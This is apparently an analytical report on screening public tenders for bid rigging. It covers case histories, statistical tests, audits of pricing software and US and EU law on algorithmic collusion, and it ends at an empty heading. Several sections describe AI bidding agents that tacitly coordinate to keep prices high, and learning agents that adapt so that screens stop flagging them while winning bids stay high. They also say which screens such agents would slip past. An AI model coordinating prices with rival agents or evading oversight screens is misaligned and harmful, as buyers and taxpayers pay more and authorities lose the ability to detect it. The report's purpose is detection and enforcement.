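In Finland, one model detected 82% of rigged tenders but also flagged 32% of competitive ones. A similar model flagged only 1% to 6% of road tenders in California, in a market with no known ring. If 5% of tenders were rigged, and a screen caught 84% of them while wrongly flagging 3% of honest ones, about 60% of its flags would be correct. But an authority entering a new market can't tell in advance whether its false-alarm rate will be closer to California's or Finland's.

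The same arithmetic casts doubt on an estimate by Fazekas and colleagues, who applied their model to 3.3 million contracts and concluded that about a third showed signs of possible collusion. The CMA cites this result as evidence of widespread rigging. But the researchers' random forest wrongly flagged 43% of honest contracts when tested on a cartel absent from its training data. At that rate, it would flag more than a third of contracts even if none were rigged. The average score across the 3.3 million contracts was 44%, close to the 42% of training contracts that the researchers had labelled as rigged. The scores may still help to rank markets by risk, but they are a poor measure of how common rigging is.

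An authority can reduce false alarms by looking for repeated flags on the same firms. With the 84% screen, each flag multiplies the odds of rigging by 0.84/0.16, or 5.25. If the firms rig either all of their shared tenders or none, the probability of rigging rises from 5% to 22% after one flag, 59% after two and 88% after three. This assumes that the screen's errors are independent, which is often untrue. Honest firms with very similar costs, for example, could trigger it every time they meet. Even so, repeated flags on the same firms are a much better lead than a single flag.

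### From a flag to a case

Interest in screens has grown partly because fewer cartel members are confessing. Applications for leniency, in which a member reports the cartel in return for a lower penalty, fell by 64% worldwide between 2015 and 2020, according to the OECD.

The Swiss competition commission, COMCO, used a screen to open a case against road builders in See-Gaster, in eastern Switzerland. The coefficient of variation and relative gap were inconclusive at first. COMCO thought this might be because the ring involved only some firms and tenders, so it picked out the tenders in which the losing bids were close together but far from the winning bid, and checked whether the same firms kept appearing in them. It then examined where those tenders were and which other firms worked nearby. Finally, it compared the suspected firms in pairs to see whether they took turns submitting low bids.

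The investigation ran from April 2013 to July 2016 and ended with fines of about 5 million Swiss francs for eight firms. The OECD describes it as the first case to begin with a statistical analysis of this kind. The firms had rigged bids between 2002 and 2009, so the screen helped to punish a ring that had already ended.

Brazil's competition authority, CADE, has a system called Cérebro ("brain") that searches procurement records for suspicious bidding patterns, similar wording in different firms' documents and clues in file metadata. Accounts differ about its role in a major case involving firefighting services. The CMA reports that information from Cérebro led CADE to open an investigation in 2018 into 14 companies and more than 500 tenders. In the OECD's account, the case started when a public buyer noticed that two bidders had given the same email address. CADE then screened the tenders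 in which the linked firms had bid, and then other tenders in which their apparent competitors had bid.

A judge authorised searches based on the screening results, although Brazilian judges usually do so only after a leniency application. The searches produced evidence that firms had exchanged sensitive information. If the OECD's account is right, the case is evidence that screens can strengthen a suspicion, but not that they can detect a bidding ring on their own. In 2025, CADE used Cérebro and other tools when it opened proceedings against 16 companies over engineering tenders worth an estimated $2.2 billion.

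South Korea has had an automated system, BRIAS, since 2006. It scores each tender on factors such as few bidders, a large gap between winning and losing bids, and many bids above the estimated price. So many tenders scored highly that officials struggled to choose which cases to investigate, much as we would expect from the base-rate calculation. Korea improved the system by 2018. The OECD reports that the authority used BRIAS to investigate and sanction 16 cases between 2007 and 2021, 13 of them from 2018 onwards. The CMA reports that BRIAS helped to identify 10 cases over the past eight years, perhaps a lower figure because it counts only cases that the system found. Both totals are small for a system that now collects data from 1,042 public buyers.

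The CMA launched its first screening tool, Screening for Cartels, in December 2017 as an app that public buyers could run on their own tenders. The app combined 12 tests of bidding patterns, prices and document metadata into one suspicion score. Because each buyer kept its data to itself, the app couldn't compare tenders across buyers or be improved using their combined experience. The CMA withdrew it in January 2020.

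*CMA unveils AI-powered tool to combat bid rigging in public procurement* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the CMA announced a trial of a new tool in January 2025, after what its chief executive called a successful pilot with one government department. By September 2026, the CMA was piloting its Bid Rigging Intelligence Tool with several public bodies, including the Ministry of Justice and the Department for Education. The CMA says the pilots have begun to produce leads, but it has not published an accuracy figure or a completed case. The UK still doesn't collect losing bids centrally, so the new tool faces some of the same obstacles as the old one.

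The US Procurement Collusion Strike Force combines prosecutors, the FBI and inspectors general from several agencies. In its first five years, it trained more than 39,000 people, opened more than 145 criminal investigations and secured more than 60 guilty pleas and convictions. These totals cover all of its work, so they are weak evidence of how much its data project contributed.

In October 2026, Russia's competition authority opened its first case based on signs of collusion that its Antikartel system had itself detected, according to *ФАС впервые возбудила дело о картеле с помощью ИИ* (2026), a report in the government's official newspaper, Российская газета. The authority suspects two firms of faking competition between 2024 and 2026 to keep prices up in tenders for the upkeep of children's educational buildings near Moscow. It has not yet established their guilt, so the case is evidence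 that an automated flag can lead to a prosecution, but not that the flag was correct.

### Suspicion and proof

The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells criticized the first UK tool in a 2019 article subtitled *Cheating at Solitaire to Sell Fool's Gold?*, which the OECD draws on in its account of the tool's flaws. The tool's designers had set the weights of the 12 tests from theory instead of learning them from proven cases, and critics considered the choice arbitrary. The tool also ignored the structure of the market. A score might therefore look precise but give a buyer little information about the risk of collusion.

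The CMA answered that a high score was only a reason to "look again and ask questions", not proof of a cartel. The OECD takes a similar view of screens in general. An authority usually needs less evidence to open an investigation than to find that a firm broke the law, and an investigation can turn up the emails or witnesses that a conviction requires.

This is a good answer to the complaint that screens can't prove guilt, but it doesn't excuse a badly designed screen. Investigations take time and can be intrusive. *Value of screening tools in cartel cases* (2023) warns that false alarms use up resources an authority could spend on real cartels. It considers a missed cartel less damaging in this respect, because the authority might still find the cartel later. But a low score could give a buyer false confidence and discourage it from reporting something odd.

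Some authorities keep their methods secret so that cartels can't adapt to them, while others publicise them to try to deter collusion. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) show that screening can still help when cartels adapt, provided that competitive firms almost always pass the test, whatever their market conditions. Such tests don't harm competitive industries or create new ways to collude, and in some settings they make collusion impossible. This requirement is hard to meet, since many of the machine-learning models above flag more than a tenth of honest contracts.

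An authority can sometimes act on a flag without accusing anyone. Porter, who helped develop the tests on the Long Island bids, told an OECD meeting that the right remedy in procurement may be to redesign the tender. A buyer can do that without proving that the bidders had an agreement.

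## Would the screens notice AI agents that coordinate tacitly?

Many of the standard screens would probably miss AI agents that coordinate tacitly. The best-known screens look for cover bids, and agents that haven't picked a winner have no reason to arrange any. Tests of whether a firm's bids are consistent with competition look more promising because they don't depend on an agreement, but poorly designed software that isn't coordinating can fail them too. No published study appears to have run the main cartel screens on bids from coordinating agents, so arguments for or against each screen rely on theory and on simulations that researchers ran for other purposes.

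### When nobody is assigned to lose

In Tai's two-seller tender, both agents bid 1/6 in the competitive benchmark, but in the run that Tai shows in detail they end up bidding about 2/3. If the two bids match exactly, the coefficient of variation is zero in both cases, so a screen for low dispersion would flag both, although the buyer pays about four times as much in the second. The relative gap can't be calculated, because it divides by the standard deviation of the losing bids and there is only one. With three sellers who all bid 1/3, it becomes zero divided by zero.

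We cannot use dispersion to detect coordination here because costs are equal and known, so competitive bids are also close together. This changes when costs are private, as in the earlier example of two suppliers with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a ceiling of 1. For that example, the table compares competitive bidding with two ways of bidding high. The coefficient of variation is the average standard deviation divided by the average bid. A "narrow loss" is a tender in which the rival ties with the supplier or beats it by less than 0.005.

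| How both suppliers bid | Average price paid | Coefficient of variation | Narrow losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitively | 0.67 | 16% | About 1% of tenders |
| Halfway between the competitive bid and the ceiling | 0.83 | 7% | About 2% |
| At the ceiling, whatever their costs | 1.00 | 0% | All |

Two agents that settle on one price and ignore their own costs would stand out clearly, even if neither submits a cover bid. The language models that mostly stayed at whatever price their market had reached might bid this way in a tender, but we can't tell from those experiments because the models' costs never changed.

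The coordination in the middle row is much harder to detect. Its bids range from 0.75 to 1, which is exactly how two competing suppliers would bid if their costs lay between 0.5 and 1. A supplier with a cost of 0.4 that bids 0.85 looks like an honest supplier with a cost of 0.7. No test that uses only the bids can distinguish the two, however many tenders it covers. An investigator would need evidence about costs, or about how one supplier responds when the other undercuts it.

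Screens based on the gap between the winning bid and the losing bids would do worse. Cover bidders leave that gap to make sure the designated winner wins. Agents with no designated winner don't need it, and their bids in the simulations tend to match or differ by one step.

Tacit coordination can produce the marks of cover bidding in two ways, though it doesn't have to. If agents learned to take turns, an agent sitting out its turn would bid high, and its bid could look like a cover bid. An agent might also bid high and lose in order to invite its rivals to raise their bids, as some of the Exeter students seem to have done.

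### Winners, correlations and sudden changes

Screens that examine who wins have a similar weakness. If two agents always submit the same bid and a random draw decides the contract, each wins about half the time, whether or not it is the incumbent and however long ago it last won. Agents that leave the winner to chance would also pass the near-tie tests that Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues (2019) use in *Using Close Bids to Detect Cartels in Procurement Auctions* to detect market division and bid rotation, whatever prices the agents charge.

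Correlated residual bids are more likely to reveal the agents, because agents that respond to the same past results should raise and lower their bids together. Suppose two agents usually bid around 0.7 but drop to around 0.4 in one tender out of ten, after one of them has undercut, and that costs hidden from the investigator add variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each agent's bids. The residual bids then have a correlation of about 0.45, which the independence test would typically detect after about 20 shared tenders.

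But the correlation in this example comes entirely from the price wars. If the agents never undercut each other, their bids stay near 0.7 and vary only with their separate costs, so the correlation is zero. The independence test would therefore detect unstable coordination but miss stable coordination, which costs the buyer more.

Other screens flag prices that are unusually steady or that change suddenly. Harrington and Imhof describe a frozen perch cartel whose prices had a coefficient of variation over time of 2.2%, compared with 9.5% after the cartel ended. Costs varied nearly as much in both periods, so the steady prices were evidence of collusion. But a language-model agent could produce equally steady prices by sticking to a round number, without considering its rivals at all.

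Harrington and Imhof consider a cartel's collapse easier to detect than its start, because members can raise prices gradually but can't control the fall. A software update might cause a similar break in AI agents' bids. If bids rose when two suppliers adopted pricing tools and fell when one replaced its tool, the dates would be valuable evidence. An authority would have to get those dates from the suppliers, since tender files don't record them. If the agents continued at the price that human bidders had reached, there might be no break to detect.

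The machine-learning screens were trained only on known rings, so their training data contains no examples of coordination without meetings, designated winners or cover bids. They might still flag prices that are high relative to the buyer's estimate, but that would be less useful if every supplier's software had been raising prices for years and the estimates had risen with them.

### Two firms with the same model

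*Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) treats the independence test as safe for honest firms under Bajari and Ye's assumptions, because a firm that doesn't communicate can't match the unexplained part of its rivals' bids. Two firms that use the same language model might match without communicating if the model makes the same mistakes for both.

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this happens. The researchers gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different sets of instructions, which made 60 agents. The agents bid for 200 rounds in simulated auctions where the highest bid won. The researchers then predicted every bid from six features of the order, including its size and urgency, and correlated the residuals.

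Two agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.078. For agents running different models, the average was 0.0001. Results ranged from −0.05 to 0.17 depending on the developer. When the prediction used only two of the six features, the same-model correlation roughly doubled to 0.110, because the agents responded similarly to the features left out. An investigator with poor cost data could therefore easily overstate how closely two firms' software is linked.

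A correlation of 0.053 is so small that two firms would have to meet in about 1,370 tenders, or 114 years of monthly tenders, before the independence test would typically detect it. The correlation also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness a model adds to its answers. The 0.053 figure is for a temperature of 0.3. With the full set of features, the interval included zero at the other four temperatures tested, and the average was close to zero from 0.6 upwards. The fall in correlation as temperature rises is unlikely to be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives some evidence that a shared model links bids, but the link looks weak and sensitive to temperature.

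Tests that examine one bidder's record at a time can't detect dependence between bidders, so investigators have to compare firms in pairs. To do that, they need to know how closely honest firms' bids usually move together. Xu and colleagues estimated this from 77,684 bids by 39 bidders over 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain. In these auctions, specialist firms bid for the right to supply the next block of transactions.

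Many bidders' residual bids were already highly correlated, partly because one firm can lawfully bid under several names. Even after the researchers removed pairs that shared a known operator, a screen could keep its false alarms to 5% only by ignoring correlations below 0.81. Also removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered that threshold to 0.50. Collecting more data wouldn't help much, because the correlations are real features of the market. With about 30 times as many auctions for the same pairs, the correlation expected by chance fell from 0.153 to 0.028, but the observed correlation barely changed.

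These bidders don't run language models, and they may all be reacting to the same fast-moving information. The threshold for suspicion in procurement could be much lower. Most pairs of firms in Bajari and Ye's highway data passed the independence test, although with a few dozen shared tenders the test would detect only large correlations. An authority should therefore measure ordinary correlations in the market it is screening before it treats any figure as suspicious.

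### Tests that need no agreement

Ortner and colleagues call a firm competitive if every bid it makes maximises its expected profit from that tender, given how its rivals bid. A supplier that avoids undercutting its rivals because it fears a price war next month is not competitive by this definition, whether or not it has spoken to them. Tests built on the definition therefore apply to tacit collusion as much as to bid rigging.

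One of them counts narrow losses. For each tender, the investigator checks whether a firm tied with its best rival or lost to it by less than some small amount, Δ. If that happens very often, the firm could have won many more contracts by shaving Δ off its bids. Write m for the firm's margin, D(b) for its chance of winning with a bid of b, and D(b − Δ) for its chance with the lower bid. A competitive firm must not gain from the cut, so

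D(b − Δ) × (m − Δ) ≤ D(b) × m.

Rearranging this gives

D(b − Δ) − D(b) ≤ Δ/m.

The left-hand side is the chance of a narrow loss. The investigator doesn't know m, but a firm wouldn't bid unless its margin at least covered the cost of preparing the bid. If that cost is at least κ, narrow losses should happen in at most a share Δ/κ of tenders.

Ortner and colleagues cite an estimate that preparing a bid for a Californian highway contract costs between 2.2% and 3.9% of the engineer's estimate. For a $100,000 contract with a preparation cost of $3,000 and a Δ of $300, a competitive firm should tie or narrowly lose at most 10% of the time. If the authority flags a firm only when this happens in more than half of 100 tenders, the chance of flagging a competitive firm is at most 0.03% by their formula. Two agents that always match each other's bids would tie in every tender, so both would be flagged.

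This false-alarm rate is much lower than that of the machine-learning screens, and the test requires no cartel data for training. But AI could weaken the assumption behind the test. If software cuts the cost of preparing a bid from $3,000 to $300, the limit on narrow losses rises from 10% to 100% and the test can't flag anyone. The authority could restore the 10% limit by reducing Δ to $30, but the test would then catch only agents whose bids match exactly and miss those whose bids usually differ by $100. Site visits and engineering work will keep preparation costs high for many construction jobs, but the cost of preparing a bid for a standard product may be close to zero.

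Tai's simulation lacks this preparation cost, and its coarse grid of bids weakens the test further. Undercutting a tie at 2/3 pays because costs are zero. If costs were 1/3, the seller would earn 1/6 either by tying or by dropping to 1/2, so the tie would be consistent with competition. An investigator who saw only the bids couldn't rule out competition. Real tenders are better suited to the test because their bids can change in steps of a dollar or less.

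The other test looks for the opposite pattern, too few near misses. *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2022) shows that extreme forms of this pattern are inconsistent with competition, whatever the bidders know about each other.

A firm fails the test if

[ln D(ρ) − ln D(0)] / ln(1 + ρ) > −1,

where D(0) is the share of tenders the firm won outright and D(ρ) is the share it would still have won with bids higher by a fraction ρ. The formula means that a 1% increase in its bids would have cost the firm less than about 1% of its wins. For example, a firm that won 50 of 200 tenders, and would still have won all 50 with bids 2% higher, gets a value of 0 and fails. The researchers add a small allowance for sampling error. Agents that always match would never fail, because a slightly higher bid would lose every contract. Agents that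 took turns with a clear gap between their bids probably would. An authority therefore needs both tests.

Neither test requires bidders to have particular information about rivals' costs, but both assume that bidders know how likely each bid is to win and choose the best one. Human firms with long experience may come close to this, but software may not. If two unconnected suppliers use tools that both bid 95% of the buyer's published estimate, they tie every time and fail the test for narrow losses, even though neither tool has ever used a rival's bid. If a language model and its rivals all round their bids on a $100,000 contract to the nearest $5,000, any outright winner wins by at least $5,000 and could have won with a bid 2% higher, so winners fail the test for too few near misses.

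Poorly trained learning agents would fail for the same reason, even if their high bids don't depend on any threat. A failed test therefore shows that something other than ordinary profit-maximising competition set the bids, but not whether the cause was retaliation, bad learning or a crude pricing rule. The cause affects what an authority should do next. For example, a supplier can fix a crude rule once somebody points it out.

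Ortner and colleagues also suggest combining tests. An authority could start with a familiar screen that sometimes flags honest firms, such as one for high prices, and pursue only the flagged firms that also fail a second test, one that competitive firms almost always pass. This keeps false alarms low but would still miss agents that pass the second test, such as the suppliers that bid halfway to the ceiling.

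### Testing the software directly

Investigators can run a bidding algorithm under different conditions to see what it would have bid, whereas sales managers can't reliably say what they would have bid. Several researchers have proposed tests that use this difference, most of them developed for posted prices.

The regret audit proposed by Hartline and colleagues needs only the record of one firm's agent. It examines each bid the agent used separately, which matters when agents take turns. Suppose Tai's two sellers alternate, one bidding 5/6 while the other bids 1. Each earns 5/12 per round on average. Whenever a seller bid 1, it could have won with 2/3, so replacing only those bids would raise its average profit by 1/3. Switching to the best single bid for every round would raise it by only 1/4.

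The auditor needs a realistic regret threshold as well as the supplier's costs. Xu and colleagues note that honest agents with erratic bids also have some regret. An authority that sets the threshold high enough to pass these agents will also pass harmful conduct that adds no further regret.

Retraining one agent is a more active test. In *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, Courthoud (2021) simulated two Q-learning sellers with five possible prices. Once they had reached high prices, Courthoud froze one seller's strategy and retrained the other, which found a more profitable strategy. Retraining produced no improvement when the frozen rival always charged the competitive price. A gain from retraining therefore suggests that the original prices weren't competitive.

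The test could miss the most stable form of tacit collusion, a gap that Courthoud's simulations don't expose. If both firms are patient and a rival would answer any undercut with a long price war, undercutting is unprofitable, and a retrained agent should learn to leave the price alone. The test catches high prices that a rival could profitably undercut, including those caused by poor learning. The comparison case used a scripted rival, so it doesn't show how often the test would flag two learning agents that were competing imperfectly.

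Courthoud accepts that nobody can make every firm in a market freeze or retrain its software, and proposes using one firm's past data instead. The auditor takes the most recent profit the agent earned from each price in each situation and uses these profits to work out a new strategy. The results were noisier, and when agents could see each other's prices, the new strategy was consistently more competitive but not significantly more profitable. In real tenders the data would also be sparser, because a supplier's live agent would have little reason to try losing bids or very low ones.

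An authority that approved every agent without access to rivals' bids would approve some that learn to keep prices high. Courthoud also trained sellers that could see their own last price but not their rival's, and they still reached prices closer to the monopoly level than to the competitive one. When one seller was forced to cut its price, it then cut the price further before returning to the old level, so it punished itself.

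*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) proposes a more systematic way to test a frozen pair of programs. For every possible combination of last-round prices, the auditor records what both programs would charge next and draws an arrow from the old combination to the new one. The finished map shows how prices would return to normal from any starting point. When programs punish undercutting, many of the routes back to a high price should first pass through the same low-price combination.

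In a simple game with three possible prices, this worked almost perfectly. The auditor counts how many starting points lead through the busiest of the nine price combinations on the way back, with a maximum of eight. The count was 1 in every competitive equilibrium and between 5 and 8 in every fully collusive one. Across 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learning agents with 15 prices each, the count correlated at 0.67 with how collusive the pair's profits were, so it accounts for a bit less than half of the variation in collusion. That is useful for choosing which programs to examine but too weak to judge any one pair.

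The map also misses programs that respond to an undercut by competing forever, because their high price is disconnected from the rest of the map. Eschenbaum and Meylahn found that trained agents rarely do this. The researchers acknowledge that a busy combination can reflect an arbitrary response to a situation the agents hardly ever met in training, and they offer no cut-off that applies across markets.

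The main obstacle in procurement is the number of situations to test. With two sellers and seven possible bids each, an auditor would need to ask only 49 questions. With five sellers and 100 possible bids each, the auditor would need to ask 10 billion, even if the sellers remember only one tender. A language-model agent reads text, so its possible situations can't be fully listed, and it may give a different answer each time. The auditor would therefore have to sample. One practical method would be to take the real record of past tenders, lower a single rival bid, and ask the agent for its next bid many times with each version. Tran and Yu did something similar with copied markets. The authority would also have to confirm that the supplier uses the software it handed over.

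### Agents that adapt to a screen

In *A Field Experiment on Antitrust Compliance*, Kawai and Nakabayashi (2023) used a test to identify 242 Japanese construction firms whose bids were inconsistent with competition. They sent letters to a random subset of these firms, explaining the test and its result. The firms that received letters changed their bids in response, and the test no longer flagged them, though it still flagged the firms that had received no letter.

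The firms that got letters don't seem to have started competing. Neither their prices nor the quality of their proposals changed significantly. Fewer of the bidders in their auctions submitted valid bids, and among firms that nearly tied, the winner still tended to be the one that had less work recently.

Ortner and colleagues suspect a similar response in the city of Tsuchiura, where close bids were unusually rare in about 400 auctions between 2007 and 2009. Screens for low dispersion flag bids that are close together, so a ring might have told its members to space out their bids. That would have created the shortage of near misses that another test detects. The evidence is only suggestive, because rings also keep a gap between bids to make sure the chosen firm wins.

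A learning agent wouldn't need a letter to change its behavior. If a flag leads to a fine that reduces its profit, the agent will tend to avoid whatever triggered the flag. Whether this helps the buyer depends on what the authority measures. *Detecting Algorithmic Collusion by Algorithms* (An, Xu and Zhu, 2025) simulated two firms and an authority that all used Q-learning. The firms chose how much to produce, and restricting output is equivalent to charging a high price. Without the authority, they produced 18% less than the competitive amount when their costs were fixed and 5% less when costs varied randomly.

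Adding the authority raised production to the competitive level when costs were fixed. When costs varied, this worked only if the authority's reward for catching collusion was at least about twice the cost of an audit. This is consistent with a general problem with private costs, which is that an authority can't easily tell a firm that is restricting production from one that has high costs.

The authority in this simulation judged firms by their output, so they could avoid penalties only by producing more. An authority that penalised low dispersion would teach agents to spread out their bids, which they could do without lowering the winning bid. The simulation therefore supports auditing outcomes more than penalising suspicious patterns.

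A badly chosen screen can even make coordination more stable. Ortner and colleagues give an example in which the authority investigates every firm in a market if the winning bid suddenly rises or falls. Take two suppliers with a discount factor of 0.4, which is too low for them to keep their bids at the ceiling without the screen. Under the screen, a supplier that undercut would start a price war, the winning bid would fall, and both would face a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, neither undercuts. Learning agents could reach the same result just by finding that price changes lead to penalties.

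### The missing experiment

Keppo and colleagues point out that firms have used language models for pricing too recently to produce large-scale public data. For now, researchers would have to generate the bids themselves to test the screens. Xu and colleagues' study comes closest to such a test because it measures the correlation of residual bids, which is a standard cartel screen, but they didn't set out to create agents that coordinate over time. The agents in Tai's simulation bid high, but Tai doesn't apply any screens to their bids.

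An experiment that filled the gap would use a repeated lowest-price tender with three to five suppliers. Each supplier's cost would depend partly on things an investigator could observe, such as distance and current workload, and partly on a hidden amount. Contracts would vary in size, bids could differ by a dollar, and every bid would become public after the award. The researchers would compare at least five kinds of market:

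- current language-model agents that meet the same rivals repeatedly but can't exchange messages, with some markets using one model and others several
- the same agents facing new, anonymous rivals in every tender, so that retaliation is impossible
- learning agents trained in simulation beforehand
- simple programs that add a fixed percentage to their costs and round the result
- a ring that chooses a winner and submits cover bids

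The researchers would use the ring to test whether the screens work at all in this setting, and the simple programs to measure how often the screens flag clumsy but independent software. Because the researchers set the costs, they could calculate the competitive benchmark for every tender. They would also copy each market partway through and force one agent in the copy to undercut, to distinguish high bids that depend on retaliation from those that don't.

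Someone who didn't know which market was which would then run the screens using only the information an authority has. The most useful result would be the share of each kind of market that each screen flags, with thresholds set so that each screen flags 5% of the competitive markets. About 100 markets of each kind would be enough to estimate these shares to within 10 percentage points. With 100 tenders per market and four suppliers, that means 40,000 bids for each kind, which is affordable with the cheaper models.

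Existing machine-learning screens should be tested in the same trial without retraining, because an authority would be using them in that state when it first encountered AI bidders. In a follow-up, researchers could fine agents whenever a screen flagged them and measure whether winning bids fell or only the number of flags did.

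## Is tacit coordination by bidding agents unlawful?

Tacit coordination is probably lawful in both the United States and the European Union if each supplier's agent only responds to published results. Both prohibit agreements between competitors, and the EU also prohibits some looser kinds of contact, but neither prohibits a high bid in itself. The legal risk is greater when suppliers put confidential data into a shared tool, and greatest when their agents message each other. No court appears to have ruled on AI bidding agents, so the closest guide is a group of US cases about software that recommends hotel prices and rents.

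### Why parallel high bids aren't enough

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, all of which require some form of agreement. *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling on hotel-pricing software by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes such an agreement as a meeting of minds or a conscious commitment to a common scheme. Two suppliers that both bid 0.70 because each expects the other to retaliate have made no such commitment. US courts call their behavior conscious parallelism. *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), a ruling by another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, confirms that conscious parallelism doesn't violate Section 1.

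A plaintiff without direct evidence of an agreement needs "plus factors" as well as parallel prices. The Third Circuit lists three kinds: a motive to conspire, conduct against the firm's own interest, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as exchanged assurances.

Coordinating agents could easily supply the first two, motive and apparent self-sacrifice, since an agent that ties at a high bid passes up the chance to profit by bidding lower. But the Third Circuit also notes that in a market with few sellers, both may reflect only each seller's expectation that its rivals would match a price cut. A supplier could therefore fail several of the screens without giving a court much reason to infer an agreement.

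EU law is a little broader because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In a 1975 case about sugar producers, the EU's Court of Justice held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do, but may not have direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans. In 1993, the court annulled most of a decision against wood pulp producers, because parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them.

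Suppliers must send their bids to the buyer, and the buyer publishes the results, so it would be hard to treat the published record as contact between bidders. Nazzini and Henderson note that scholars disagree about whether US or EU law covers collusion that arises between algorithms without human intention or awareness.

### Separate agents reading public results

Suppose two suppliers each build their own agent and give it only their own costs and the record of past bid openings. If one agent undercuts and the other responds with a month of low bids, this is still conscious parallelism. The same is probably true if managers notice that neither agent undercuts any more and leave the software unchanged. In Bea's words, antitrust law doesn't require a business to "turn a blind eye to information" just because its competitors have it too.

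The legal risk is greater if a supplier uses its bids to send messages. A high losing bid is ambiguous, since every bid has to contain some price, but a distinctive pattern in the last few digits, like the one the Alberta market monitor suspected, is harder to explain as ordinary business. A court might treat such a pattern as an invitation to coordinate, and a rival's matching pattern as acceptance.

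The US Federal Trade Commission can also act against "unfair methods of competition" without proving an agreement. But in 1984, an appeals court set aside the commission's order against makers of petrol additives over pricing practices that each had adopted independently. The court wanted evidence of anticompetitive intent, or of the lack of a legitimate business reason. Prompting an agent to keep industry prices high might be evidence of intent, but "maximise long-run profit", the kind of instruction that researchers have given to language models, probably would not be.

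### Rivals that buy the same tool

The Las Vegas Strip hotels in *Gibson* had adopted the same pricing software over about a decade. Its supplier, Cendyn, advertised that clients accepted its recommendations 90% of the time. The hotels' guests dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with one another, and they never alleged that the software used one hotel's confidential data to advise another. Their remaining claim was that the hotels had separately licensed the software and prices then rose, which the Ninth Circuit held was not enough to show an antitrust violation. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

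Bea compares the software to a market-research firm that several hotels hire. The hotels might all raise prices after learning the same things about their customers, but each would still want to win guests from the others. The comparison is less convincing for an agent that also decides whether to undercut rivals. A software supplier could train copies of one agent against each other and sell them to competing firms. The agents could then already have learned to keep prices high together, without any exchange of confidential data.

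*Gibson* leaves some room to challenge this. The hotels could reject any recommendation, and the court expressly didn't decide whether a firm restrains trade when it lets a third party make binding pricing decisions for it. A supplier whose software submits bids without human review is closer to that situation, at least if the software company controls how the agent behaves.

The vendor's sales pitch may also matter. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), the US antitrust agencies argued that firms can break the law without dealing directly with each other if they accept an invitation to act together by signing up with a common software provider. A pitch promising that "rivals who use our agent won't undercut you" would look much more like such an invitation than one promising better cost estimates.

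The American Antitrust Institute, which favors stronger enforcement, asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider. In *AAI Asks En Banc Ninth Circuit to Reconsider Panel's Algorithmic Collusion Opinion*, it objects that the ruling exempts these software contracts from the rule of reason, under which courts weigh an agreement's harms and benefits. Applying that rule wouldn't make shared software illegal, but it would let a court examine the effect on prices without first finding an agreement among the competitors.

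### Confidential data in a shared tool

Hub-and-spoke collusion requires an agreement among competing firms, not just a common software supplier. Lawyers call the supplier the hub, its contracts with the firms the spokes, and the agreement among the firms the rim. If the rim is an agreement to fix prices or rig bids, it is illegal per se, which means the court doesn't need to examine its effects.

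In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels allege that the hotels continuously sent non-public prices and occupancy figures to Cendyn's software. They say each hotel knew its rivals were doing the same, and that the hotels followed the software's recommendations 90% of the time. The software allegedly scored hotels on how often they overrode it. Between 2017 and 2019, occupancy fell 8% while room revenue rose about 22%. This was surprising because casinos had traditionally sold rooms cheaply to attract gamblers.

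The Third Circuit held in July 2026 that these allegations, taken together, plausibly described a price-fixing agreement. The hotels' ability to override the software didn't rule out an agreement, because firms can agree on a price without always charging it. Their adoption of the software over 14 years didn't rule one out either, because the alleged coordination came later. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't find the software unlawful or settle how it works, as Baker McKenzie's *United States Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Case* (2026) emphasises.

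Two cases against Yardi, which sells rental-pricing software, show how much legality depends on the way such software uses competitors' data. In *Duffy v. Yardi*, tenants allege that ten landlords agreed to share non-public data through the software, according to Morgan Lewis' *US District Court Denies Motion to Dismiss Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims* (2024). A federal judge in Seattle let the case proceed and treated the allegations as per se price fixing, which Holland & Knight (2024) describe as a departure from all earlier decisions on algorithmic collusion. In *Mach v. Yardi*, a California court ruled for the defendants in October 2025. The evidence showed that Yardi didn't use one landlord's data to generate recommendations for competing landlords, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Rejects First Algorithmic Price Fixing Case to Reach Summary Judgment* (2025).

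When Glad gave the speech *Old Crime, New Code* in May 2026, the trial courts had dismissed both hotel cases, while the Seattle judge had allowed *Duffy* to proceed. Glad attributed the split mainly to whether the plaintiffs had shown a rim, meaning an agreement among the competitors themselves. The Third Circuit's reversal in July narrowed the split. Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim can survive if competitors allegedly pooled sensitive data to generate recommendations, but not if they only used the same software.

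In a tender, the sensitive data might include cost estimates, spare capacity, or which firms plan to bid. In the earlier private-cost example, a supplier with a cost of 0.4 bids 0.52 against four rivals but 0.70 against one. A tool using data from other customers' accounts could recommend the higher bid if the data showed that only one rival was preparing to bid. The buyer would pay more even though nobody had threatened retaliation or assigned a winner.

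Collusion between competitors that use the same intermediary may be easier to establish under European law. In 2016, the Court of Justice considered Lithuanian travel agencies that shared an online booking system, whose operator had sent them a message about capping discounts. It held that if agencies knew about the message, a court could presume they had taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Customers of a bidding tool could be in a similar position if its vendor openly told them about a common minimum margin.

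### What the RealPage judgment would miss

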